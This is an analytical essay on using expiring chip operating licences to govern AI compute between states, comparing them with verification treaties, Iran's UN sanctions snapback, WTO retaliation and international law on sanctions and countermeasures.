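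A baseline ruleset would leave the sanction possible but make it less harmful. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, since it would guarantee some computing that no issuer could take away. They suggest that authorities could permanently approve popular AI models and other common workloads, enough that most chips running finished models would need no operating licence. If 80,000 of B's 100,000 chips did only approved work, a refusal would stop the other 20,000. At the same assumed rent, B would lose $960,000 a day instead of $4.8 million and could hold out longer in the tariff talks. But the issuer couldn't reliably correct a baseline later, so chips might go on running an approved model after somebody found a dangerous use for it.

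Finally, an issuer can refuse renewal openly. Suppose inspectors report the 3,000 missing chips, B has a chance to answer, a council of treaty members formally finds B noncompliant, and A announces that it will sign no more licences until the chips return. This is plainly a sanction, since A is penalising B for its conduct, but it is an open one, and B knows how to end it. Supporters of expiring licences could reasonably say they intended this use.

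Even then, the timing may be political. A might have known about the missing chips for two years and reported them to the council only when the tariff talks collapsed. B would then have lost its licences because of a trade dispute over cars, even though the finding was correct and the procedure fair. Declared sanctions have the same weakness, because governments often overlook violations by allies that they would punish in rivals. A public finding lets other states ask why A waited and whether it has treated C and D in the same way.

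## Two other positions: an open political veto, and no outside switch

Some writers accept that renewing a chip licence is a political decision and want governments to make it. A government that can refuse renewal could stop a dangerous AI project that no treaty clause foresaw, or keep one state from getting far ahead of the others. Other people agree that the decision is political but conclude that no outsider should be able to switch off another country's chips. They would instead have states check one another's conduct and decide openly how to respond to a breach.

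### The Compute Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could temporarily halt the training of AI models above a certain size. The proposal includes operating licences, a register of chips, limits on chip production and export controls. Each licence would allow a chip a set number of operations, after which the owner would have to apply for more.

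The budget can be small enough that nobody can finish a very large training run on one round of licences. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a figure that often appears in regulatory proposals, and a data centre has 100,000 chips. If each chip gets a budget of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, together they can perform:

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁹ = 5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is half the threshold, so the developer has to seek renewal before the run is complete, and the authority can refuse. The drawback is that renewals would be frequent. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second would use up this budget in about 14 hours, and even a short delay at the licensing office would interrupt its work.

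A written rule could set the same limit, but Al Ramiah and her co-authors doubt that any fixed figure would stay right for long, since algorithms improve and AI systems may fail in unpredictable ways. Under the proposal, an expert panel would revise the threshold regularly and regulators could act fast, much as the European Commission can change the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. An authority with this power could refuse a renewal because of something it had just learned, even if the developer had followed every rule.

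The proposal compares such advance enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before they pay their workers. The comparison is only partly apt, because an employer works out the tax from published rates, whereas an authority that refuses renewals because of the current level of risk must first decide what that level is.

A pause is easier to defend if it applies to everyone. If the issuer's own chips stop too, a false alarm harms the issuer as much as anyone else, so it has less reason to invent one. But because the issuer licenses chips individually, it could also pause only one country's chips and call that a response to risk.

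### A veto that each side holds over the other

Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto as one way to preserve the balance of power between major states. In its simplest form, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew operating licences. They don't expect the blocs to do this regularly. The veto is meant to give leverage to a bloc that has fallen behind, so that it can press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

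The argument for giving it that leverage is that a state with better AI can use it to speed up AI research, so a small lead could grow until nobody else can catch up. A rival that is still strong militarily might then feel pressure to attack while it can. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aimed at dominance. Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less explosive version of this idea. A lapsed licence stops a data centre without damaging it, and a new licence allows it to restart.

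Suppose the leading bloc has 1,000,000 chips, the lagging bloc has 200,000, and each signs the other's licences. If both refuse to renew, and a chip earns the $2 an hour assumed earlier, their daily losses are:

- Leading bloc: 1,000,000 × $2 × 24 = $48 million
- Lagging bloc: 200,000 × $2 × 24 = $9.6 million

The leader loses five times as much, along with its advantage in computing power, so it has good reason to negotiate. It can also refuse renewals in return, which should discourage the lagging bloc from threatening a refusal over a minor dispute. But lost rent is a crude measure of who would give in first. If the lagging bloc's banks and hospitals depend on its 200,000 chips, it might give in before the leader does.

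Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrower veto, under which a bloc could stop only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments of existing models, so ordinary services would keep running during a dispute. They acknowledge that this would be harder to build, and the blocs would also have to agree on what counts as a new kind of training.

The leader may not want to sign either version, because a veto of this sort would require it to give up a very large technological advantage. Aarne and Petrie think it would much prefer to offer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, such as a promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. It could then keep its lead. A lagging state has reason to find this inadequate, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it might be too weak to hold the leader to the promise. The lagging state would do better to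 demand a veto early, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain for one.

### What a veto holder may ask for

Aarne and Petrie warned, in discussing shared rulesets, that governments could extract "excessive concessions". The warning applies more strongly to a mutual veto, because a bloc that refuses to sign the other's licences keeps its own chips running unless the other bloc retaliates.

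They also mention the opposing argument that a group of states able to hold up the whole system might use this power to demand a fair share of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. People would call the same refusal leverage or extortion depending on what the group asked for.

A treaty could try to separate the two by listing acceptable demands. It might allow a bloc to ask for slower training or access to a model, but not for lower tariffs. This would keep unrelated disputes out of licensing decisions, at least officially. It would not limit how much a bloc could demand, though, because access to the leader's best model could be worth more than any tariff cut.

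An open veto deals with the problem of disguise. If a bloc announces that it will sign no more licences until the other side shares a model, every government knows why the chips stopped and can judge the demand. But the state whose chips stopped is still just as dependent on that bloc.

### Chips that go missing

Even states that dislike a general veto might accept a refusal to renew licences for chips that their owners have lost. Aarne and Petrie use the term "missing chips problem" for the case described earlier, in which a government hides chips and blames thieves. They point out that this excuse is plausible only if chips really disappear sometimes.

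Suppose one chip in 1,000 is lost or stolen each year, and a state has 5 million. It could falsely report 5,000 missing every year without surprising anybody, and after four years it might have 20,000 chips in a hidden building. Nobody can prove whether the chips were really lost or stolen, so even an honest government with the same losses makes its rivals more suspicious with each report.

Refusing licences for the missing chips does not harm an honest government, but it would shut down a secret data centre that a dishonest government was running on them. An honest government and its rivals therefore both want the refusal, and such agreement is rare in disputes about renewal.

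The refusal can restore confidence only if other states can verify it. If the owner's government issued the licences, it could keep signing them in secret, so other states would need a share in the decision or a reliable way to inspect it. Better security at ordinary data centres would also help, because a report of 5,000 thefts would be hard to believe if chips almost never disappeared.

### Agreements that only verify

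Under a verification-based agreement, as Aarne and Petrie describe it, a state can use its chips to prove facts about the work they have done, but no outside body can stop the chips. For example, a state might show that none of its training runs exceeded an agreed size, without revealing what it trained. If it broke the limit or refused to provide the proof, other states could stop selling it chips, impose sanctions or abandon the limits themselves.

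Such an agreement has no licences to withhold, so nobody can pass off a punishment as a lapsed licence, and a government that wants to punish another has to do so visibly. The owner of the chips also knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse, for instance if the request is illegal, although it may face retaliation.

The weakness is that the violator's chips keep running while other governments decide what to do. Each side therefore has to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it.

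### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when that would be so. Two blocs have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly violate it. If one side detects a violation, it drops the limits as well, and both race to build the most powerful AI. Neither side gains by cheating first as long as:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The terms have the following meanings:

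- U(W) is how much a bloc values winning the race without a catastrophe, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the bloc that cheats first wins the race, if no catastrophe prevents it.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is a bloc's expected value from cheating. The 1 on the right is what it gets by staying in.

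In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1:

1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × P(W|D) < 1

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74

Cheating would look worthwhile to a bloc only if it put its chance of winning above 74%, or odds of about three to one. At 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81.

Both inputs are rough guesses. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of states. The figure would be near 1 for states that care little about gaining more than they have, and might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value every extra resource equally. They based the 10% risk on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the survey figure to 10% because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future as a whole, which might include cooperation.

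The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is not worthwhile even for a bloc that is certain to win if no catastrophe occurs. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W), a threshold of 33% when U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), but that does not follow from their inequality.

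They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 74% to 68%, because a failed attempt to cheat is less bad for the state that tries it.

A state that is far ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if concessions from the other side raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

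### Fast responses and sudden collapse

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on a ruleset in the chips, if verification can deal with the danger. Under verification, B's chips aren't locked, so B can respond as soon as it catches A cheating. A gets only a short head start, and its chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. Under a ruleset, A might spend years secretly finding a way around the controls. When A used that workaround, B's chips would still be restricted, and B would need time to lift the restrictions.

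The same reasoning extends to operating licences. Suppose A starts a forbidden training run and stops renewing B's licences on the same day. If the cutoff raises A's chance of winning from 55% to 90%, the value of cheating in the main example rises from 0.74 to about 1.22, which turns cheating from a bad bet into a good one. With a mutual veto, B could stop A's chips too, so A would gain little unless it had secretly freed its own chips from the licence check.

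Under verification, the agreement could collapse very suddenly, because all the chips that had stayed within the limits could switch to forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie expect that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. In their model, this danger makes the agreement more stable, since a higher P(doom) gives both sides more reason to keep it. But the model assumes that each side judges the other's conduct correctly, and a false alarm could start a race that neither side wanted.

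Real disputes would also include smaller incidents, such as a refused inspection or an unverified model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. But after discovering one secret data centre, other states would still wonder whether there were more.

Verification would be too slow if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that this was not particularly plausible. Treaty drafters would have to revisit that judgement as AI systems improved, because if such a rapid advantage became plausible, a ruleset that blocks the work in advance would be safer than an agreement that relies on a response.

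### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

The public dispute over remote switches has so far concerned American export controls. In May 2025, US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to combat smuggling. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report that the bill would require tracking technology and could allow further measures, including remote kill switches.

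That summer, the United States lifted its restrictions on sales of the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had any backdoor access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

About a week later, in August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered both governments. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects built-in controls that could disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent. Reber lists equipment that contains Nvidia's processors, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar.

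PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises the technical objections. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, as an example of the trouble hard-coded backdoors cause. It also distinguishes a hardware switch from software that can find or wipe a lost phone. Users can turn the software off, and engineers can patch its flaws.

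Nvidia has a commercial interest in objecting, because foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that the US government can disable. Its objections also apply only partly to a treaty licence, because a state that joined the treaty would know about the licence check and would have consented to it. If the check were in firmware, engineers could repair a flaw in it. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low. A check built into the hardware would be harder for an owner to defeat, but also harder to repair.

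A treaty would not remove the suspicion of hidden controls either. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the security processor for another bloc's chips might deliberately build flaws into the licence mechanism that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They recall speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards. One of their remedies is to design the components jointly and require each side to justify every choice.

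China objected to a switch that Nvidia says does not exist, so it seems very unlikely to accept a real one under foreign control. It might if it received the same power over American chips, as it would under a mutual veto.

### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, the Chip Security Act has focused on locating chips. Republican Tom Cotton's Senate bill would have required location checks within 180 days and added stronger "secondary" protections later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), a revised text, offered a choice of methods, including audits at the customer's site, company certifications and signals that verify a chip's location.

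The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

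Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice on exported chips. Rehman objects that the inspections are only "periodic" and that an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move incriminating equipment first. She would make the inspections random or give very little notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected for a different reason, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff told him they could of course do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, since officials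 would not have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling.

By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip export measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold to other countries. The Act was not yet law on 5 December.

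Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying he does believe computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

The Act is closer to verification than to an operating licence. If a location check showed that someone had diverted a chip, the chip would keep working, and American officials would have to prosecute the seller, refuse further export licences or take some other action. But only the United States would do the checking under the Act, whereas in a verification treaty China could demand the same proof about American data centres. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction in July to the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill.

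## Does reversing the default remove the judgment?

No state has yet lost its AI chips to an expired licence, but governments have built other penalties that take effect unless enough states act to stop them. Two examples are the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran and trade retaliation under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The drafters of both wanted to prevent an offender, or a friendly state, from blocking the penalty by withholding its agreement. Both have a long enough record for us to see who ended up making the decisions.

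### How snapback works

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme, in a deal with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and arranged for the Council's sanctions to be lifted once IAEA inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. The UN's summary of the meeting (2015) mentions a process for "automatically reinstating the sanctions" if Iran did not comply.

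The process has four steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
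4. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions apply again when the 30 days run out.

Russia and China can normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback a permanent member can use its veto to bring sanctions back. This gives great power to a participant that is also a permanent member. France, for example, can notify the Council that it believes Iran has significantly failed to perform its commitments, and then veto the resolution that would stop the sanctions from returning. No court or inspector has to agree with France. According to the UN's account of a Council meeting in September 2025, the British representative said the process required only notification of what a participant "believes" to be significant non-performance.

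### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions on Iran. In August 2020 it still notified the Council, as a participant, that Iran was in significant non-performance. The UN (2020) circulated the American legal argument that Resolution 2231 itself gave the United States a fixed right to start snapback, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change the resolution.

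Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, and Niger, which held it in September, took no action on the notification, and the Council never voted. The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government treated them as in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Although Iran had by then openly exceeded some of the deal's limits, the attempt failed because other governments did not accept that the United States could still trigger the sanctions, and because UN sanctions work only if governments carry them out.

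A chip licence would not give other governments the same chance to refuse. Suppose state A issues state B's licences, then leaves the treaty but keeps its private key. Even if every other party agreed that A had lost the right to decide about B's chips, the chips would still accept only A's signature until somebody replaced the public key in their firmware.

### The European notification of 2025

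By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, although the deal allowed only 3.67%. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, inspectors could no longer verify the stockpile. Unlike the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were still in the deal, although China and Russia disputed their right to trigger snapback. The E3 also had a deadline, because the snapback provision would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

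In a letter earlier that August, the E3 (2025) said they were prepared to trigger snapback unless Iran agreed to a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted an offered extension. The British representative later said that to get the extension, Iran would have had to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium stockpile and return seriously to negotiations. On 28 August the E3 notified the Council. According to the E3 (2025) notification, each government was acting individually, so a letter from any one of them would have been enough.

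South Korea, as Council president, introduced the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained, including South Korea. The resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto.

Russia and China made a last attempt to delay the sanctions with a draft resolution that would have extended the deal for six months, until 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). The UN recorded that it failed on 26 September, again with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The same day, Iran's foreign minister and the IAEA said that inspectors were back in Iran. RFE/RL (2025) reported that the Europeans considered this insufficient, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

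Reversing the default mattered here. If the Council had instead voted on imposing sanctions, the nine members who opposed relief would have been just enough to pass them, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. Supporters of expiring licences can fairly cite this as a case in which a violator's friends could not block the consequence.

### What the Europeans still had to decide

The E3 had to decide when to trigger snapback. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. If so, the E3 had grounds for snapback for about six years before they triggered it. They did so seven weeks before the option expired. Until then, they could offer to leave it unused in return for concessions. They may have had good reasons to wait, but those reasons did not come from the resolution.

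States also disputed whether Iran's conduct counted as non-performance, even though the deal's main limit was 3.67% enrichment and Iran had clearly exceeded it by enriching uranium to 60%. China argued that the American withdrawal had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance, and Iran denied breaching the deal at all. A chip treaty could face the same dispute even with a limit as exact as Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations, because B might admit exceeding the cap but argue that A had broken the treaty first.

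The parties also disagreed about whether the E3 had completed the deal's staged process for settling complaints, which Russia's ambassador had praised in 2015 for its "reliable filters". The E3 had invoked the process in January 2020. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification a violation of that process, and Russia argued that the E3 had not exhausted it, according to Security Council Report (2025). According to a letter circulated by the UN (2025), snapback similarly starts with the referral of a complaint, not with the notification.

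None of these disagreements stopped the 30-day clock. The E3 could act on their own reading of the facts and the procedure, and their opponents needed nine votes and no vetoes to stop them. The main lesson for chip licences is that a reversed default takes power from states that would have blocked a penalty and gives it to whoever can trigger one.

### A year of disputed sanctions

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). After the first vote, Iran's ambassador said his country recognised no obligation to implement the decision, according to the UN. China and Russia maintain that snapback was invalid and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

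China and Russia have acted on their view that the UN sanctions on Iran do not bind them. The committee that oversees the sanctions held no meetings between late September 2025 and early June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It did consider 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time the two states sent a message that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The committee also did not approve an updated sanctions list or eight experts the UN had proposed for its monitoring panel, apparently because China and Russia objected.

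*Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the dispute had held up the choice of the Council's committee leaders for a record eight months. In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that China and Russia were still effectively blocking the sanctions committee's work.

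The monitoring panel's mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it, whereas the committee, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, has no fixed term. Eleven members voted on 17 September to extend the mandate and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The mandate expired on 26 September without the panel ever having had any members.

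The sanctions continue by default until the Council votes to lift them, so Russia and China cannot end them with a veto. A veto could end the panel because the Council had to keep renewing it. An operating licence also ends unless it is renewed, but its issuer doesn't have to vote in public and defend the decision, as Russia and China had to.

The British government insists that the sanctions remain binding on every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The United States has been seeking a new body to monitor them, Massoud reported in October in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a body may find violations, but it can't make a government that rejects the sanctions enforce them.

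Lifting the UN sanctions on Iran would be harder than restoring them was. One government's notification can bring them back, but a resolution to lift them needs nine votes in the Security Council, and any permanent member can veto it. Iran wanted economic relief when it signed a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, after more than three months of war. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that this relief depended on a deeply divided Security Council.

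An issuer of chip licences could reverse a cutoff much more easily, by issuing a new signature. That limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes the cutoff more useful in bargaining, because the issuer can promise to end it as soon as the other side gives in.

### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade before the WTO, a ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing state could block it. GATT members authorised retaliation only once in nearly half a century, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to restrict imports of American wheat flour.

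The WTO reversed this rule when it opened in 1995. Its members adopt a ruling, and later authorise retaliation, unless all of them agree not to. Lawyers call this reverse consensus. The state that asked to retaliate would have to oppose its own request to block it, so authorisation is practically certain once the request is properly before the members.

However, the complaining state must first convince a panel, usually of three trade specialists, which hears both sides and publishes its reasons. Either side can appeal on points of law. If the complaint succeeds, the losing state normally gets a reasonable period to change its conduct, with 15 months as a guideline, and another panel can decide whether it has done enough. Only then can the winner ask to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, and the losing state can demand arbitration over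 the amount.

Arbitration can change the penalty enormously. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda brought a case against American restrictions on online gambling, which it won. It asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, while the United States valued the harm at $500,000. In 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million:

$21 million ÷ $3,443 million ≈ 0.6% of the request

An issuer of chip licences faces no comparable limit unless the treaty sets one. In the earlier example, B moved 3,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret site, and A withheld the licences for all 100,000. A rule of equivalence might have confined the refusal to the missing 3,000, or perhaps to a somewhat larger number if B had gained from hiding them. Someone would have to calculate that number, as the arbitrators did for Antigua.

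WTO members authorised Antigua's retaliation in January 2013, almost ten years after the case began. Antigua could still choose whether to retaliate, and it continued to seek a settlement with the United States. The delay came from hearings, appeals and negotiations. A chip treaty could not wait ten years to stop a dangerous training run, but its drafters could set much shorter deadlines for these steps without leaving the decision to the state that wants the penalty.

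### How the WTO's automatic step broke down

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears the appeals, has seven seats, and members fill them by ordinary consensus. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case.

Members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing state can therefore block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges, and its opponent never reaches the stage at which retaliation is almost automatic. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The United States made such appeals in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye.

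The reverse consensus rule is still in force, but a state can keep it from applying by blocking an earlier step that requires ordinary consensus. To get around this, the European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, though the United States has stayed out. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without WTO authorisation if an opponent appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body while it is unable to hear cases. The EU then decides for itself whether to impose the penalty, which the WTO's procedure was meant to prevent.

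The effect of a similar breakdown under a chip treaty would depend on what the paralysed body had to approve. If the issuer could refuse a licence only after a panel had found a violation, a state could keep a violator's chips running by blocking appointments to the panel, as long as the issuer obeyed the treaty. If the issuer needed the panel's approval for each renewal, blocking appointments would stop the chips of every state that relied on those renewals, including states that had complied.

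### A penalty without a notification

The table sets the two regimes beside a basic operating licence whose issuer has no treaty obligation to explain itself.

| | Iran snapback | WTO retaliation | Basic chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the penalty in motion | A participant notifies the Security Council | The winner of a case asks to retaliate | The issuer sends no new licence |
| What someone must establish first | Nothing beyond the participant's stated belief | A violation, and the amount if the loser disputes it | Nothing |
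| How the target's friends can stop it | Nine votes in the Council and no veto | Only if every member agrees, including the winner | They can't, unless they can also sign licences |
| Who carries it out | Governments, some of which may refuse | The state that won the case | The chips themselves |

Snapback is closer to the basic licence than WTO retaliation is, because a participant can begin it without proving anything to an independent body. But the E3 had to send a dated letter (UN document S/2025/538) that accused Iran of significant non-performance and gave it 30 days to respond. During that month the Council's members argued about the accusation in public meetings and cast recorded votes. Iran and Russia could cite the letter when they called the notification unlawful.

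An operating licence lapses without a letter like the notification that triggers snapback. The issuer still makes a judgment when it decides whether to renew, but other governments may never see it, as they would a snapback notification or a WTO ruling.

The E3 could also use their trigger only once, because they could no longer threaten to restore the sanctions once these were back after 27 September 2025. An issuer of week-long licences would be able to refuse renewal every week, so it could threaten to refuse in January, drop the threat in February and repeat it in March.

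## Is refusing to renew a sanction in law?

A government could let another state's chip licences lapse purely to punish that state and still be acting lawfully. International law has no settled definition of a sanction. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, called the term imprecise and observed that people often use it for action by a group of states or an international organisation. A court would instead ask whether the issuer was obliged to renew. If not, its reasons for refusing would usually not matter. Refusing despite an obligation would be a breach unless the issuer had a legal excuse.

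### When a state may simply stop

The main authority is a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States in 1984. Most of it concerned American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports, but Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid in 1981, later cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, banned all trade with the country.

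The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's main court, held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit". The exception is a state that has committed itself to continue, by treaty or through some other specific obligation. The two countries did have a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, so the court considered whether each measure was compatible with it:

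- The embargo broke the treaty. The United States closed its ports to Nicaraguan ships on the same day that it gave notice to end the treaty, which required a year's notice. Twelve judges supported this finding and three opposed it.
- The sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.
- Ending the aid could have done so only in exceptional circumstances. Aid is voluntary, and the American law that authorised it already made its continuation depend on the president's view of Nicaragua's conduct.

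A refusal to renew chip licences could resemble the embargo or the end of the aid, depending on the treaty. If state A has promised to sign new licences for state B as long as B meets certain conditions, a refusal while B meets them is a breach, like the embargo. If A has only agreed to consider renewal in light of B's conduct, B is closer to Nicaragua's position as a recipient of aid, because B knew the terms when it accepted them.

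A treaty might also set up the licensing system without saying whether A must renew. B could argue that the duty is implied, because no state would put locks on its own chips under an agreement that let A stop the chips at will. The judgment gives B some support, since the court accepted that a duty to avoid unfriendly acts might follow by necessary implication from a treaty's text. But the court held that a state does not defeat a treaty's purpose by doing something the treaty expressly permits. If the treaty instead expressly reserved A's right to refuse renewal, B's argument would probably fail.

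The 1956 treaty also had an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The court decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary, because the text did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, after the United States had already been criticising them for four years. An issuer that had known about missing chips for two years before citing them as a security threat would have the same problem. Its defence would be much easier if the chip treaty allowed any measures the issuer considered necessary.

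### Lawful sanctions and accidental breaches

If A has no duty to renew, its refusal is normally retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. The International Law Commission gives embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A does not have to prove that B did anything wrong, warn B in advance or keep its response in proportion. The refusal may well be a sanction in the ordinary sense, because A wants to penalise B, but B would have no legal complaint.

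If A does have a duty to renew, it cannot defend itself by saying it did nothing. Under Article 2 of the commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state can commit a wrongful act by omission. The commission notes that states have brought at least as many claims over omissions as over positive acts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible for damage to British warships because it knew, or must have known, of the mines in its waters and gave no warning.

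A breach does not require bad intentions unless the obligation refers to them. If A has promised to deliver licences by Thursday and misses the deadline because a clerk put B's application aside, A has broken its promise even though nobody wanted to hurt B. A flood or other extreme event that made signing impossible might excuse A as force majeure, but an ordinary computer failure that A could have prevented probably would not.

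Under Article 3, a state also cannot excuse a breach by showing that its domestic law allowed or even required it, so a new export control in A's law would be no defence to a claim under the treaty. A cannot blame an independent licensing agency either, because international law attributes the conduct of all a state's official bodies to that state.

The legal position is less direct if an international organisation issues the licences, because the commission's 2001 articles do not cover the responsibility of organisations. The commission drafted a separate set for them, with broadly similar rules, in 2011. If several governments must each sign a licence, each is in principle responsible for its own refusal, so B would need to know which government had refused.

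### When a refusal can be a countermeasure

When A deliberately breaks a duty to renew, it may still have an excuse if its refusal was a countermeasure, a breach that international law permits because it answers an earlier breach by B. The commission set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54. The articles are not a treaty, although courts often rely on them. Some members of the commission thought the procedural conditions were too strict and inconsistent with earlier decisions.

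B must actually have broken an obligation. A state that acts on its own reading of the facts does so at its own risk. If A refuses to renew B's chip licences because satellite pictures seem to show a secret data centre, and the building turns out to be a cold store, A has broken the treaty, however reasonable its mistake.

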